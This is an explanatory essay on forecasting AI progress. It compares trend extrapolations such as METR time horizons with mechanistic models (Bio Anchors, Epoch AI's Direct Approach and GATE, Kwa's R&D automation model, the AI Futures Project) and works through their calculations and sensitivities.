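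Such a large revision after one result was risky. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end was about what METR had measured for Opus 4.5, and the high end was well above anything the long-run trend predicted for 2026.

### Measuring near the ceiling

The interval was so wide because Opus 4.6 could already do most of METR's tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even the enlarged set as "nearly saturated". When METR added the Mythos preview on 8 May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time horizon.

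Close to the ceiling, the result depends heavily on the curve that METR fits. It models a model's chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours as

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)),

where h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is then h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is 12 hours, a β of 1 gives an 80% time horizon of three hours, while a β of 0.6 gives a little over one.

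Failing very short tasks that should be easy can raise a model's measured 50% time horizon. These failures make the fitted curve of success rate against task length shallower, which pushes the 50% point towards longer tasks. When METR recalculated the result for Opus 4.6 as if it had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the assumed performance was strictly better. Its 80% time horizon almost doubled.

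Other reasonable choices also change the estimates. Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public reduces the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to just over 7. Nearly all the difference comes from RE-Bench, so METR thinks it mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result. The human completion times are uncertain too. METR finds that a single person's time is within a factor of about three of a task's true length in 80% of cases. People had completed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks under timed conditions, so METR had to estimate the times for the rest.

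Even if the time humans take on each task were measured perfectly, each doubling of that time might not make a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that it does. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

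Leading models crossed most of that easy range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose time horizons in version 1.1 are about 4 minutes and 60 minutes. Some of the apparent acceleration since 2024 may therefore come from the scale, but the scale cannot explain rapid growth after the time horizon passed half an hour.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no measure of AI capability has equal units. A rise of one degree on a thermometer always means the same amount of warming, whereas benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much. If he is right, a trend that is straight on one measure could be curved on another equally valid one, so a claim that progress is accelerating needs to specify the measure.

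### Has progress accelerated?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several measures. It used the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks. To each it fitted eight curves:

- a single straight line
- separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models
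- a straight line that may bend once
- five curves that steepen over time, from a line with a slight logarithmic bend to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

Epoch AI used a series of backtests to compare the curves, each adding one more observation to the data. The main comparison used the curves' forecast errors over the following six months. Epoch AI also dropped individual observations or short blocks of data to check whether a different curve came first.

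On three of the four measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved roughly two to three times as fast. A single line did best on the fourth measure, WeirdML V2. That test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not trained models for those conditions. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change in slope hard to detect.

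The curve that predicted best would have been difficult to use in advance, because a forecaster in early 2024 would have had to know that reasoning models were coming and how quickly they would improve. The comparison also did not show which curve future progress will follow, since several of the steepening curves predicted almost as well. A six-month test cannot distinguish a hyperbola from a pair of straight lines if they differ mainly after two or three years.

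All three measures that accelerated depend largely on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can use those answers to train models by trial and error. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement, and models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. The models were improving, however. According to Faisal, METR rated Opus 5.5's designs "borderline above the bar", when a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

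Ordinary office work shows a similar gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two models at the top of its own index. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated 80% time horizons with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

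METR has always described its tasks as cleaner than real work, so a large gap in level does not refute its trend. A forecaster could correct for a constant gap by subtracting a fixed number of doublings. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a year and a half at 3.6 months per doubling. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolated one between June and October. If that continues, the gap will keep growing and a fixed correction won't work.

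### The case for relying on trends alone

Despite these problems, extrapolating trends has often predicted better than the arguments against it. Scott Alexander collects examples in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would level off, and they kept falling. Energy forecasters made the same mistake about the growth of solar power. In early 2026, a team from Wharton fitted curves to METR's data and predicted a slowdown, but the next model's result did not fit their forecast. Alexander accepts that every exponential must end, but argues that this gives no reason to expect it to end now.

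People who expect sudden acceleration have overestimated progress. In 2025 the researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought there were reasonably good arguments for very fast progress that year, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Progress that fast could have produced a time horizon of eight hours by August, but GPT-5 reached a little over two. Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) estimated a doubling time of 135 days for that year, compared with about 210 historically, so growth had sped up, but by far less than the argument about reinforcement learning had allowed for.

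For a forecaster who knows nothing about what drives a trend, Alexander recommends Lindy's Law, which says that a process will typically last about as long again as it has lasted already. If the present is equally likely to fall at any point in a trend's life, a trend that has lasted T years has a probability of

T / (T + t)

of lasting at least t more. Counting from 2019, AI's trend is seven years old. It then has a 50% chance of lasting another seven years, and a 2/9 or 22% chance of ending within two.

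Under Lindy's Law, the chance that a trend will soon change depends on when it began. Epoch AI's comparison suggests that the trend in AI capabilities changed when reasoning models arrived in late 2024. Counting from then makes the current trend about two years old, which raises the chance of a change within two years from 22% to 50%. Lindy's Law does not indicate whether the next change will be a slowdown or another acceleration.

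In *Scribble-based forecasting*, the blogger Dynomight suggests a simpler method: draw many plausible continuations of the data by hand, and count how many cross a threshold by a given date. Unlike a single fitted curve, the scribbles reflect the forecaster's uncertainty about the trend's shape. But the forecaster's beliefs about what drives progress still influence which scribbles look plausible, and nobody else can inspect those beliefs.

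Past data may not be enough to choose between very different forecasts. Suppose a capability index rises by 10 points a year for two years. One forecaster fits the straight line y = 10t, and another fits the curve y = 10t + t(t − 2). Over those two years the two fits never differ by more than one point, too little to notice in noisy data. They differ by 3 points at the end of year 3 and by 35 at the end of year 7, when the straight line reaches 70 and the other curve reaches 105. More accurate measurements would help, but studying what is pushing the index up may be the quickest way to find out which fit is right.

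## How do models of compute, algorithms and investment produce a forecast?

Developers have made AI more capable mainly by spending more on training, getting more computing power for each dollar, and finding more efficient algorithms. The first models of these drivers compared the compute a developer could afford with the compute a milestone would require. Later models also allowed for the possibility that AI would speed up compute growth and algorithmic progress.

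### Biological anchors

Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020) asked when a developer would be able and willing to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution. In her model this becomes possible in the first year t when

spending(t) × operations per dollar(t) × algorithmic efficiency(t) ≥ R,

where R is the number of operations that the training would take with 2020 algorithms.

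Cotra could project the three terms on the left from past data, but nobody knew R, so she took guesses from biology. These included the computation a human brain does from birth to adulthood, about 10²⁴ operations, and the computation done by all animal brains over evolutionary history, more than 10⁴⁰. She put most of the weight on values between these, for a neural network that uses about as much computation as a brain and learns from tasks lasting from seconds to years. She combined the resulting forecasts in a linear pool, weighted by judgement, which had a median of 2052.

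Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares her inputs with later data from Epoch AI, using an analysis by John Crox. The figures are yearly growth factors, and the first entry under "expected" follows from the other two.

| | Expected | Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in the largest training runs | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 |

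On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic efficiency accounts for about three-quarters of the shortfall. Cotra's main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image-recognition model had halved every 16 months, a gain of 1.7 times a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers had been trying to do well on that image test. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model.

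Alexander describes the gap to AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people) as about twelve orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Growth of 3.6 times a year would close that gap in 22 years, and growth of 10.7 times a year would close it in 12. Cotra's median was later than 22 years of growth implies, partly because she expected each kind of growth to level off.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that estimating R was the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Alexander thinks R mattered less, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out and using only the most plausible one barely changes the forecast. The arithmetic partly supports him, since at the growth Cotra expected, R would have to be wrong by more than five orders of magnitude to move the date by ten years, as the growth error did. But her anchors differed by more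 than that, and nobody can measure R before such a system exists.

In 2023 Tom Davidson replaced Cotra's steady growth rates with equations in which research spending drives progress in chips and algorithms, and spending accelerates as AI takes over more work. This moved the median forecast earlier, to 2043. When Crox reran the model with Epoch AI's growth figures, the result was 2030. Alexander notes that 2030 matches what forecasters now expect, but agreeing with other forecasters is a much weaker test than correctly predicting an event.

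### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI's Direct Approach (2023) estimates the compute requirement from language models instead of brains. It uses a hypothetical judge who reads text and tries to tell whether a human expert or an AI model wrote it. If the judge would have to read about as much as a whole scientific paper to be sure, the model can probably do scientific work.

The link to compute is the model's avoidable loss, L − E. An ideal judge gains that much evidence, on average, from each token (a word or piece of a word). The calculation runs as follows:

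1. Choose how much text a human judge should need. Epoch AI's 80% interval is 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, with a midpoint of about 21,000 on a logarithmic scale.
2. Divide by how much slower a human judge is than an ideal one. The median guess is 53, so an ideal judge would need about 400 tokens.
3. Find the avoidable loss that makes this true. If the judge wants odds of 100 to 1, the total evidence must reach ln 100 = 4.6, so the loss per token is 4.6/400, or about 0.012.
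4. Use the scaling formula for loss to find the compute that reaches this level. With Epoch AI's central values, it is about 10³² operations.

Epoch AI treats the result as an upper bound, since developers may find a method that needs less compute than imitating human text. It therefore lowers the estimate from 10³² to 10³⁰ FLOP, moving it towards the roughly 10²⁵ FLOP used in the largest training run of 2023.

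The compute estimate is extremely sensitive to the second step's guess about how slow human judges are. Under the scaling formula, halving the avoidable loss takes about 90 times as much compute. Epoch AI's 15th and 85th percentiles for the slowness are 10 and 290, and moving from one to the other changes the compute requirement by more than nine orders of magnitude before the final adjustment. Epoch AI calls the slowness perhaps the most subjective parameter in the model.

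Epoch AI estimated when transformative AI would arrive by extrapolating spending, hardware and algorithmic progress until effective compute passed the requirement. The model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025, 57% by 2030 and 85% by 2050, with a median of 2029. Its estimate of algorithmic progress started from computer vision, where efficiency had risen 2.5-fold a year. This is one reason its date was earlier than Cotra's, which used a rate of 1.3, and it is much closer to the later figure of 3.0. Epoch AI said the result was what a well-informed extrapolation would predict, not its overall view.

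### How GATE connects AI to the economy

The Direct Approach takes growth in spending from the past. In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), spending depends on what AI can earn. The model contains a loop:

1. Investment pays for computing hardware and for research into better chips and algorithms, which together raise effective compute.
2. Developers use part of this compute to train more capable AI, which can do a larger share of the economy's tasks.
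3. The rest runs "digital workers", copies of the AI that do those tasks.
4. Human and digital workers produce output, together with buildings, machines and natural resources.
5. Society consumes part of the output and invests the rest, some of it in AI, and the loop begins again.

Research has diminishing returns. If S is the efficiency of algorithms and I is yearly spending on improving them, the growth rate of S is

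θ × I^λ × S^(−φ),

where θ sets the starting rate. With the default values λ = 0.14 and φ = 0.32, doubling the spending raises the growth rate by only 10%, while each tenfold gain in efficiency cuts it by about half. Keeping the growth rate constant through a tenfold gain would therefore take almost 200 times as much spending.

The share of tasks AI can do rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, from a lower threshold to T, the compute needed to automate all tasks. Suppose AI can already do 10% of tasks, the threshold is 10³¹ operations and T is 10³⁶. At 10^33.5 operations, halfway between them on the logarithmic scale, AI can do 55%. The distance between the threshold and T, which Davidson called the FLOP gap, determines whether automation is sudden or gradual.

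Tasks that AI can't yet do hold back output. If digital workers supply 100 times as much labour to half of all tasks and labour on the other half stays the same, the economy's total labour input rises only 2.7-fold under GATE's default settings. It rises 5.2-fold if the displaced human workers move to the remaining tasks, and the default simulation assumes that they move freely.

A hypothetical planner chooses the level of investment that maximises the value of all future consumption. With the default settings, the planner invests about $25 trillion in AI in 2025. That is about 50 times the $500 billion that OpenAI's Stargate project had announced, which was to be spent over more than one year. The world economy then grows by 23% in 2027, a forecast that Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, call extremely unlikely to be correct.

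Potlogea and Ho tried three changes to the GATE model: lower returns to research, investors unsure how far automation can go, and workers who cannot change tasks. The first two reduced initial AI investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, still far above the actual level. With all three, growth was still 12% a year once AI could do 40% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho are unsure why investment is so much higher in GATE than in reality. They suggest that investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes, or may know of costs that the model leaves out, such as robots for physical work.

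Part of the explanation is that GATE calculates the investment that would be best for society as a whole, whereas companies invest according to the profits they expect to keep. Epoch AI recommends using GATE as a guide to how investment and automation affect each other, not as a source of precise predictions. Some of GATE's other assumptions bias its forecasts downward. It leaves out technological progress outside AI, and its starting rate for algorithmic progress is a doubling each year, compared with the threefold growth in Epoch AI's data.

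Still, the failure was useful because it was visible immediately. GATE's date for full automation may take decades to test, but anyone could compare the investment it calculated for 2025 with actual spending that year.

### Kwa's eight-parameter model

METR's simple model of February 2026, by Thomas Kwa, leaves out the wider economy. It takes compute and the number of researchers as given and calculates when AI will automate 99% of AI research and development (R&D). It is small enough to work through in full. The first equation describes progress in algorithms:

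S′ = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β).

S is algorithmic efficiency, S′ is how fast it is increasing, L is the human research workforce, C is compute and f is the fraction of R&D tasks that AI can automate. L/(1 − f) is the human labour on each remaining task. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and compute. With a higher β, the difficulty of finding improvements rises faster.

The second equation describes automation:

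f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E)).

C × S is the effective compute of the best AI, E is the effective compute at which AI can automate half of R&D tasks, and σ is the logistic curve. The automation velocity, v, determines how quickly f rises with effective compute. Raising f from 50% to 73% requires effective compute to grow by a factor of e^(1/v).

Kwa forecasts 99% because the logistic curve never reaches 100%. The curve is one of several assumptions that Kwa chose to be conservative, but the assumption that extra compute can make up for any shortage of labour favours faster progress.

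| Input | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth of S in January 2026 | fivefold a year |
| f in January 2026 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Labour's share of returns, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Total returns, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| β | 0.3 to 1 |
| L | doubles every year until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| C | grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more slowly: twofold in 2030, falling to 1.25-fold by 2058 |

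### A worked example

Suppose f is 0.4 in January 2026, 1/v is 2.5, and compute and efficiency keep growing 2.6-fold and fivefold a year. The logistic curve becomes a straight line if f is expressed as log odds, ln(f/(1 − f)). The calculation then has three steps:

1. The log odds are ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.4 at the start and ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.6 at 99%, so they have to rise by 5.0.
2. Each unit requires the logarithm of effective compute to rise by 2.5. The total is 12.5, which means multiplying effective compute by about 270,000.
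3. Effective compute grows 2.6 × 5 = 13-fold a year, so its logarithm rises by ln 13 = 2.56 a year. The time needed is 12.5/2.56 = 4.9 years.

AI would therefore automate 99% of AI R&D in late 2030. The next table shows how many years this would take across Kwa's ranges for f and 1/v.

| 1/v | f = 0.25 at the start | f = 0.4 | f = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| 2.5 | 5.5 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
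| 4.2 | 9.3 | 8.2 | 7.5 |

Knowing exactly how much AI can automate today would typically change the forecast by about a year, while knowing how quickly automation responds to better AI would change it by about five years.

### What happens when compute slows

The example assumes that S keeps growing fivefold a year, but in Kwa's model that depends on labour and compute. Dividing the first equation by S gives the growth rate of S:

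g_S = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(−β).

For this rate to stay constant, the growth of the first two terms has to cancel the decline of the third. If g_C is the growth rate of compute and g_H is that of L/(1 − f), this means

α × g_H + ζ × g_C = β × g_S,

so the steady rate is

g_S = (α × g_H + ζ × g_C)/β.

(These are continuous rates, so fivefold growth a year is ln 5 = 1.61.) Slower compute growth therefore reduces effective compute directly through C and indirectly because algorithms improve more slowly. Slower growth in effective compute also slows the growth of f, which leaves less human labour for each remaining task.

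The next table includes all these effects. Its inputs are α = 0.21, ζ = 0.69 and β = 0.65, which are near the middle of Kwa's ranges, with 1/v still at 2.5 and the human workforce growing 10% a year. The table shows the rates that the model approaches once AI has automated most tasks.

| Yearly growth of compute | Yearly growth of S | Yearly growth of effective compute | Time from 90% to 99% automation |
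|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6-fold | 3.8-fold | 10-fold | 2.6 years |
| 2-fold | 2.7-fold | 5.3-fold | 3.6 years |
| 1.25-fold | 1.4-fold | 1.8-fold | 11 years |

A slowdown takes time to have its full effect, because research continues to benefit from the compute and automation already achieved. It also matters less if it begins late. With the same exponents, solving the two equations year by year gives these dates:

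| Assumptions | 99% automation |
|---|---|
| Effective compute keeps growing 13-fold a year | late 2030 |
| Compute and labour keep growing, and S follows Kwa's equation | early 2031 |
| Compute and labour slow in 2029, as Kwa expects | late 2031 |
| The same slowdown, with f = 0.375 and 1/v = 2.85, the midpoints of Kwa's ranges | early 2033 |

Kwa's own median comes from many simulations that draw the parameters from their ranges. It is late 2032 in the post's summary and mid-2032 in its list of results. Both dates are close to the one in the last row, so the simple calculation is a good approximation of the simulations.

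### What drives Kwa's forecast

Kwa found that β and 1/v affect the date most. Even with β at 0.9, near the top of its range, the median is only 2034, and 1/v would have to exceed 3.6 to delay it to 2036. Labour's share of the returns matters surprisingly little, because compute and automated labour both grow quickly and either can drive progress.

Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. That confidence depends on the input ranges. The simulations assign zero probability to values outside them and vary nearly all the inputs independently. They also keep the equations fixed, so they leave out the possibility that the last tasks are much harder to automate than a logistic curve implies.

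Past data would be a poor guide to this. Running the worked example backwards at 13-fold growth a year gives an f of 19% in January 2025, 8% in January 2024 and 3% in January 2023. At 8%, automation would have raised research output by less than 2%, far too little to detect. This is why Kwa thinks a backtest is probably not feasible. Researchers could still use older data to test how compute and labour affect algorithmic progress, which would help to narrow β but reveal almost nothing about v.

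Future data will be more informative. In the worked example, f reaches 65% in January 2027, when the labour multiplier, 1/(1 − f), would be 2.9. Researchers could estimate v from two or more measurements of this multiplier, which is often called uplift.

### Measuring how much AI helps researchers

The most reliable way to measure uplift is to randomly decide, for each task, whether people may use AI. METR (2026) found this increasingly hard. Some software developers refused to work without AI on half their tasks, even for $50 an hour, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without it. The experiment therefore missed the people and tasks AI probably helped most, and METR thinks its estimate was likely too low.

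METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a less demanding method. An AI model read 5,305 records of seven METR staff members using Claude Code, a programming tool, and estimated how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. If all research were like those tasks, f would be between 0.33 and 0.92, a much wider range than Kwa's. But people choose to use AI where it helps, so savings on those tasks overstate the savings on research overall.

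In July, Kwa (2026) estimated uplift from how much code Anthropic's staff produce. Anthropic had reported that each contributor was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and AI has not sped up the other half, a standard economic formula gives an uplift of 8^0.5 = 2.8. This estimate barely changes if coding and other work are better or worse substitutes than the formula assumes. However, AI may write longer code for the same job. If it writes 1.8 times as much, the uplift falls to about 2. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagree.

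This figure measures how much faster each researcher works, whereas the February model counts extra researchers. Making everyone 2.5 times as fast is generally worth at least as much as having 2.5 times as many researchers, because a larger team has to coordinate and may duplicate work. So Kwa's July estimate implies that f was at least 0.6 at Anthropic, compared with 0.53 by mid-2026 in the worked example. The difference is small given the uncertainty about how much of the extra code is useful.

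### How well can researchers measure algorithmic progress?

Kwa says the two main uncertainties in forecasts of this kind are how to measure algorithmic progress and how effective compute relates to automation. Any estimate of algorithmic progress depends on what counts as equal performance.

For language models, *GATE* cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that algorithmic efficiency grows by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or 2.5-fold. That is less than half the sixfold gain that Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated in 2025. From 2012 to 2023, the earlier estimate compounds to about 22,000-fold. To find the sources of this gain, Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), removed individual innovations from small models and retrained them. Together with estimates from other studies, these experiments explained less than a 100-fold gain. Most of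 the rest came from replacing the LSTM, an older type of neural network, with the transformer, whose advantage grows with scale.

The gain from a new algorithm can depend on the scale at which it is measured. Suppose two methods perform equally well at some level of compute, but when the new method is given x times that compute, the old one needs x^1.2 times to match it. The new method is then about four times as efficient at 1,000 times the original compute, and about 16 times as efficient at a million times. Comparing the methods only on small models would show almost no progress, even though the gain on the largest models is substantial. Part of what forecasters count as algorithmic progress may therefore depend on growing compute, and would slow if that growth slowed.

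A single efficiency figure also doesn't distinguish between kinds of progress. *GATE* points out that some techniques reduce the compute needed for existing abilities without adding new ones, while a new architecture might make new tasks possible but save little compute on old ones.

These uncertainties affect the date in Kwa's forecast, which depends on the growth of effective compute, but an error in measured efficiency can partly cancel out. If a forecaster has observed how quickly automation rose in the past, a lower estimate of efficiency growth implies a higher v, because the same rise in automation came from less progress. The next table shows this for the worked example. The second column keeps 1/v at 2.5. The other two columns adjust v so that the log odds of automation rise at the same rate as in the example while compute grows 2.6-fold a year.

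| Yearly growth of efficiency | Years to 99%, v fixed | Years to 99%, v adjusted | Years to 99%, v adjusted and compute growth cut to 1.25-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 10.3 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| 3-fold | 6.1 | 4.9 | 7.6 |
| 5-fold | 4.9 | 4.9 | 6.8 |
| 6-fold | 4.6 | 4.9 | 6.6 |

If compute keeps growing at its past rate, the adjusted model gives the same date for any efficiency estimate, because it just extends the trend in automation. The estimate matters when growth in compute slows, since the forecast then depends on how much of the past rise came from compute and how much from algorithms. The last column probably understates the delay, because it assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same rate even with less compute for experiments.

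## How do current AI forecasts combine trends with mechanisms?

The AI Futures Project's model, which Kwa simplified to make his own, produces one of the most detailed forecasts that use both methods. It uses a trend to set how capable AI has to become to reach a milestone, and equations for compute, labour and automation to determine when it gets there. Since August 2026, the forecasters have done this with three different trends and mixed the results, and each forecaster then adjusts the mixture by judgement.

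The main milestone is the Automated Coder (AC), an AI so capable at coding that a leading lab would rather lose its human software engineers than lose the use of AI for coding. In the model, an AI qualifies if it could use 5% of the lab's compute to match the output of all the lab's current coders working without AI.

### How a trend sets the target

The original version, from December 2025, took its target from METR's time-horizon trend:

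1. Choose the time horizon that an AC would need.
2. Estimate from past data how much effective compute each doubling of the time horizon takes, and add up the doublings that remain.
3. Simulate the growth of effective compute and find the date when it reaches the total.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, put the required time horizon at one year with 80% success, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 10.4 doublings from the 1.5 hours that AI had reached when the update appeared in April. If the time horizon doubles every four months while effective compute grows tenfold a year, each doubling takes a third of an order of magnitude of effective compute, and all 10.4 take about 3.5 orders of magnitude.

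That total assumes every doubling is equally hard. The next table also shows what happens if each doubling takes 10% less or 10% more effective compute than the last.

| Compute needed for each doubling | Orders of magnitude to AC | Arrival if effective compute grows tenfold a year | Arrival if it grows threefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 10% each time | 2.2 | mid-2028 | late 2030 |
| Stays the same | 3.5 | late 2029 | mid-2033 |
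| Rises by 10% each time | 5.6 | late 2031 | early 2038 |

The rows depend on the trend and the columns on the mechanism. The first row assumes superexponential growth, meaning that the curve steepens as effective compute rises. Kwa pointed out that the choice of row, a single parameter, can move the model's AC date from 2028 to about 2050. METR found that simplifying the model's equations changed its conclusions fairly little, so the disagreement about dates comes more from inputs like this one than from the model's complexity.

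Putting a trend inside a mechanism can also count the same cause twice. Until August 2026, the forecasters calibrated the model as if AI were progressing only as fast as human researchers could have managed alone. Suppose human researchers alone would raise effective compute by 1.0 order of magnitude a year, and AI's help increases that to 1.2. If the time horizon doubles three times a year, each doubling takes 0.4 orders of magnitude, but the old calibration would give 0.33. The simulation, which includes AI's help, would then predict a doubling every 3.3 months instead of every four. The forecasters corrected this once they thought AI's contribution was no longer negligible.

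### The AI 2027 model and titotal's critique

The project's earlier model accompanied *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI automates coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent within the year. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were later. The model forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", a slightly stronger milestone than AC. One version extended METR's trend and, with Eli Lifland's median parameter values, gave January 2027 if the trend was superexponential and September 2028 if it was exponential.

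In June 2025 a blogger known as titotal published a long critique of this model, much of it about the superexponential curve. On that curve each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes d months, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

d + 0.9d + 0.81d + … = 10d.

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. Starting from 15 minutes, AI reaches tasks of a working month after 28 months on this superexponential curve and after 42 on an exponential one. A starting horizon of 15 seconds, which is 60 times shorter, would delay the superexponential date by only eight months and the exponential date by 27. So the assumed shape of the curve largely determined the forecast, and the measured ability of current AI had little influence.

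titotal also argued that the curve fitted METR's past data badly, and that a graph the forecasters had circulated did not show the curve in their own model. The forecasters accepted that the graph was wrong. The error was large enough to affect how the forecast later looked. By early 2026, as Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, calculate, time horizons had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the model, but at only 0.66 times the pace on the graph.

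They kept the superexponential curve. They argue that some future AI will outperform people on tasks of any length, so its time horizon will be infinite, and a curve can reach infinity in finite time only if it grows faster than exponentially. This is a reasonable argument for a curve that steepens eventually, but it doesn't establish how soon or how sharply, and a forecast for the next few years depends on both. Kokotajlo reported in December 2025 that switching to a plain exponential moved his model's AC date from 2029 to 2034.

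### A five-year revision with little new data

The December 2025 model moved the arrival of a superhuman coder to December 2031, again with Lifland's median values. That was more than three years later than the old model's exponential version and almost five years later than its superexponential one. The forecasters divided the five years roughly as follows:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less acceleration from AI-assisted research before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
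| New parameter estimates, mostly for the time-horizon trend | 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in the leading lab's compute and workforce | 1 year |
| Treating compute for experiments as a separate input to research | 1 year |

The first change corrected two mistakes. The old model had no diminishing returns, so if AI doubled the speed of research, algorithms improved twice as fast forever. AI also sped up research too early in the old model. The speed-up was set to be halfway to its milestone value, on a logarithmic scale, when effective compute was halfway to the milestone in orders of magnitude. For example, if a superhuman coder makes research four times as fast, research would already be twice as fast at the halfway point. A bug in this calculation had exaggerated the effect further.

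Only about 0.6 years of the delay came from new data, which showed 80% time horizons growing more slowly than the old parameters implied. Almost all the rest came from changes in the equations and in the forecasters' assumptions. The new model gave a 9% chance that a superhuman coder would arrive before the old model's median date. A distribution from one set of equations leaves out the chance that the equations are wrong, and here revising them and the assumptions moved the forecast by several years. Lifland had partly allowed for that chance in April 2025, when he gave a median of 2030 although the model's was December 2028.

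The next revision, in April 2026, moved the forecasts earlier instead. Kokotajlo's AC median went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project attributes this mainly to new evidence. Results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 continued the fast trend that began in 2024, and METR's version 1.1 had made that trend steeper. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

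Part of the steeper trend came from METR's change of tasks. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon required for an AC from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. On an exponential trend with a four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the forecast arrival of AC forward by more than six months. The target in a trend forecast can depend on judgement as much as any parameter in a mechanistic model does.

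### Anchoring the forecast to coding uplift

Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to AC, and perhaps no finite one does, so the forecasters looked for other trends. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two more "anchors", or ways to set the effective compute that AC requires. The forecasters' preferred anchor is coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a lab's software engineers.

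An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they extrapolate uplift minus 1. If uplift is u₀ today and U at the milestone, and uplift minus 1 doubles every d months, the time to the milestone is

t = d × log₂( (U − 1)/(u₀ − 1) ).

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 at AC, and a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1. Growing from 1 to 19 takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so counting from August 2026, AC arrives in May 2028. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

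| Inputs | Doublings | Arrival of AC |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| Uplift of 4 today | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| Uplift of 1.04 today | 8.9 | April 2030 |
| Uplift of 32 at AC | 5.0 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.2 | November 2027 |

The target matters much less here than for time horizon, where plausible values range from a month to many years. The present level matters more and is poorly known. The figure of 4 comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026, and 1.04 is the low end of METR's experimental estimates, which METR thinks are too low. Kokotajlo chose 2 partly because Ryan Greenblatt had privately estimated 1.7 for AI research labour as a whole, and the figure for coding alone should be higher.

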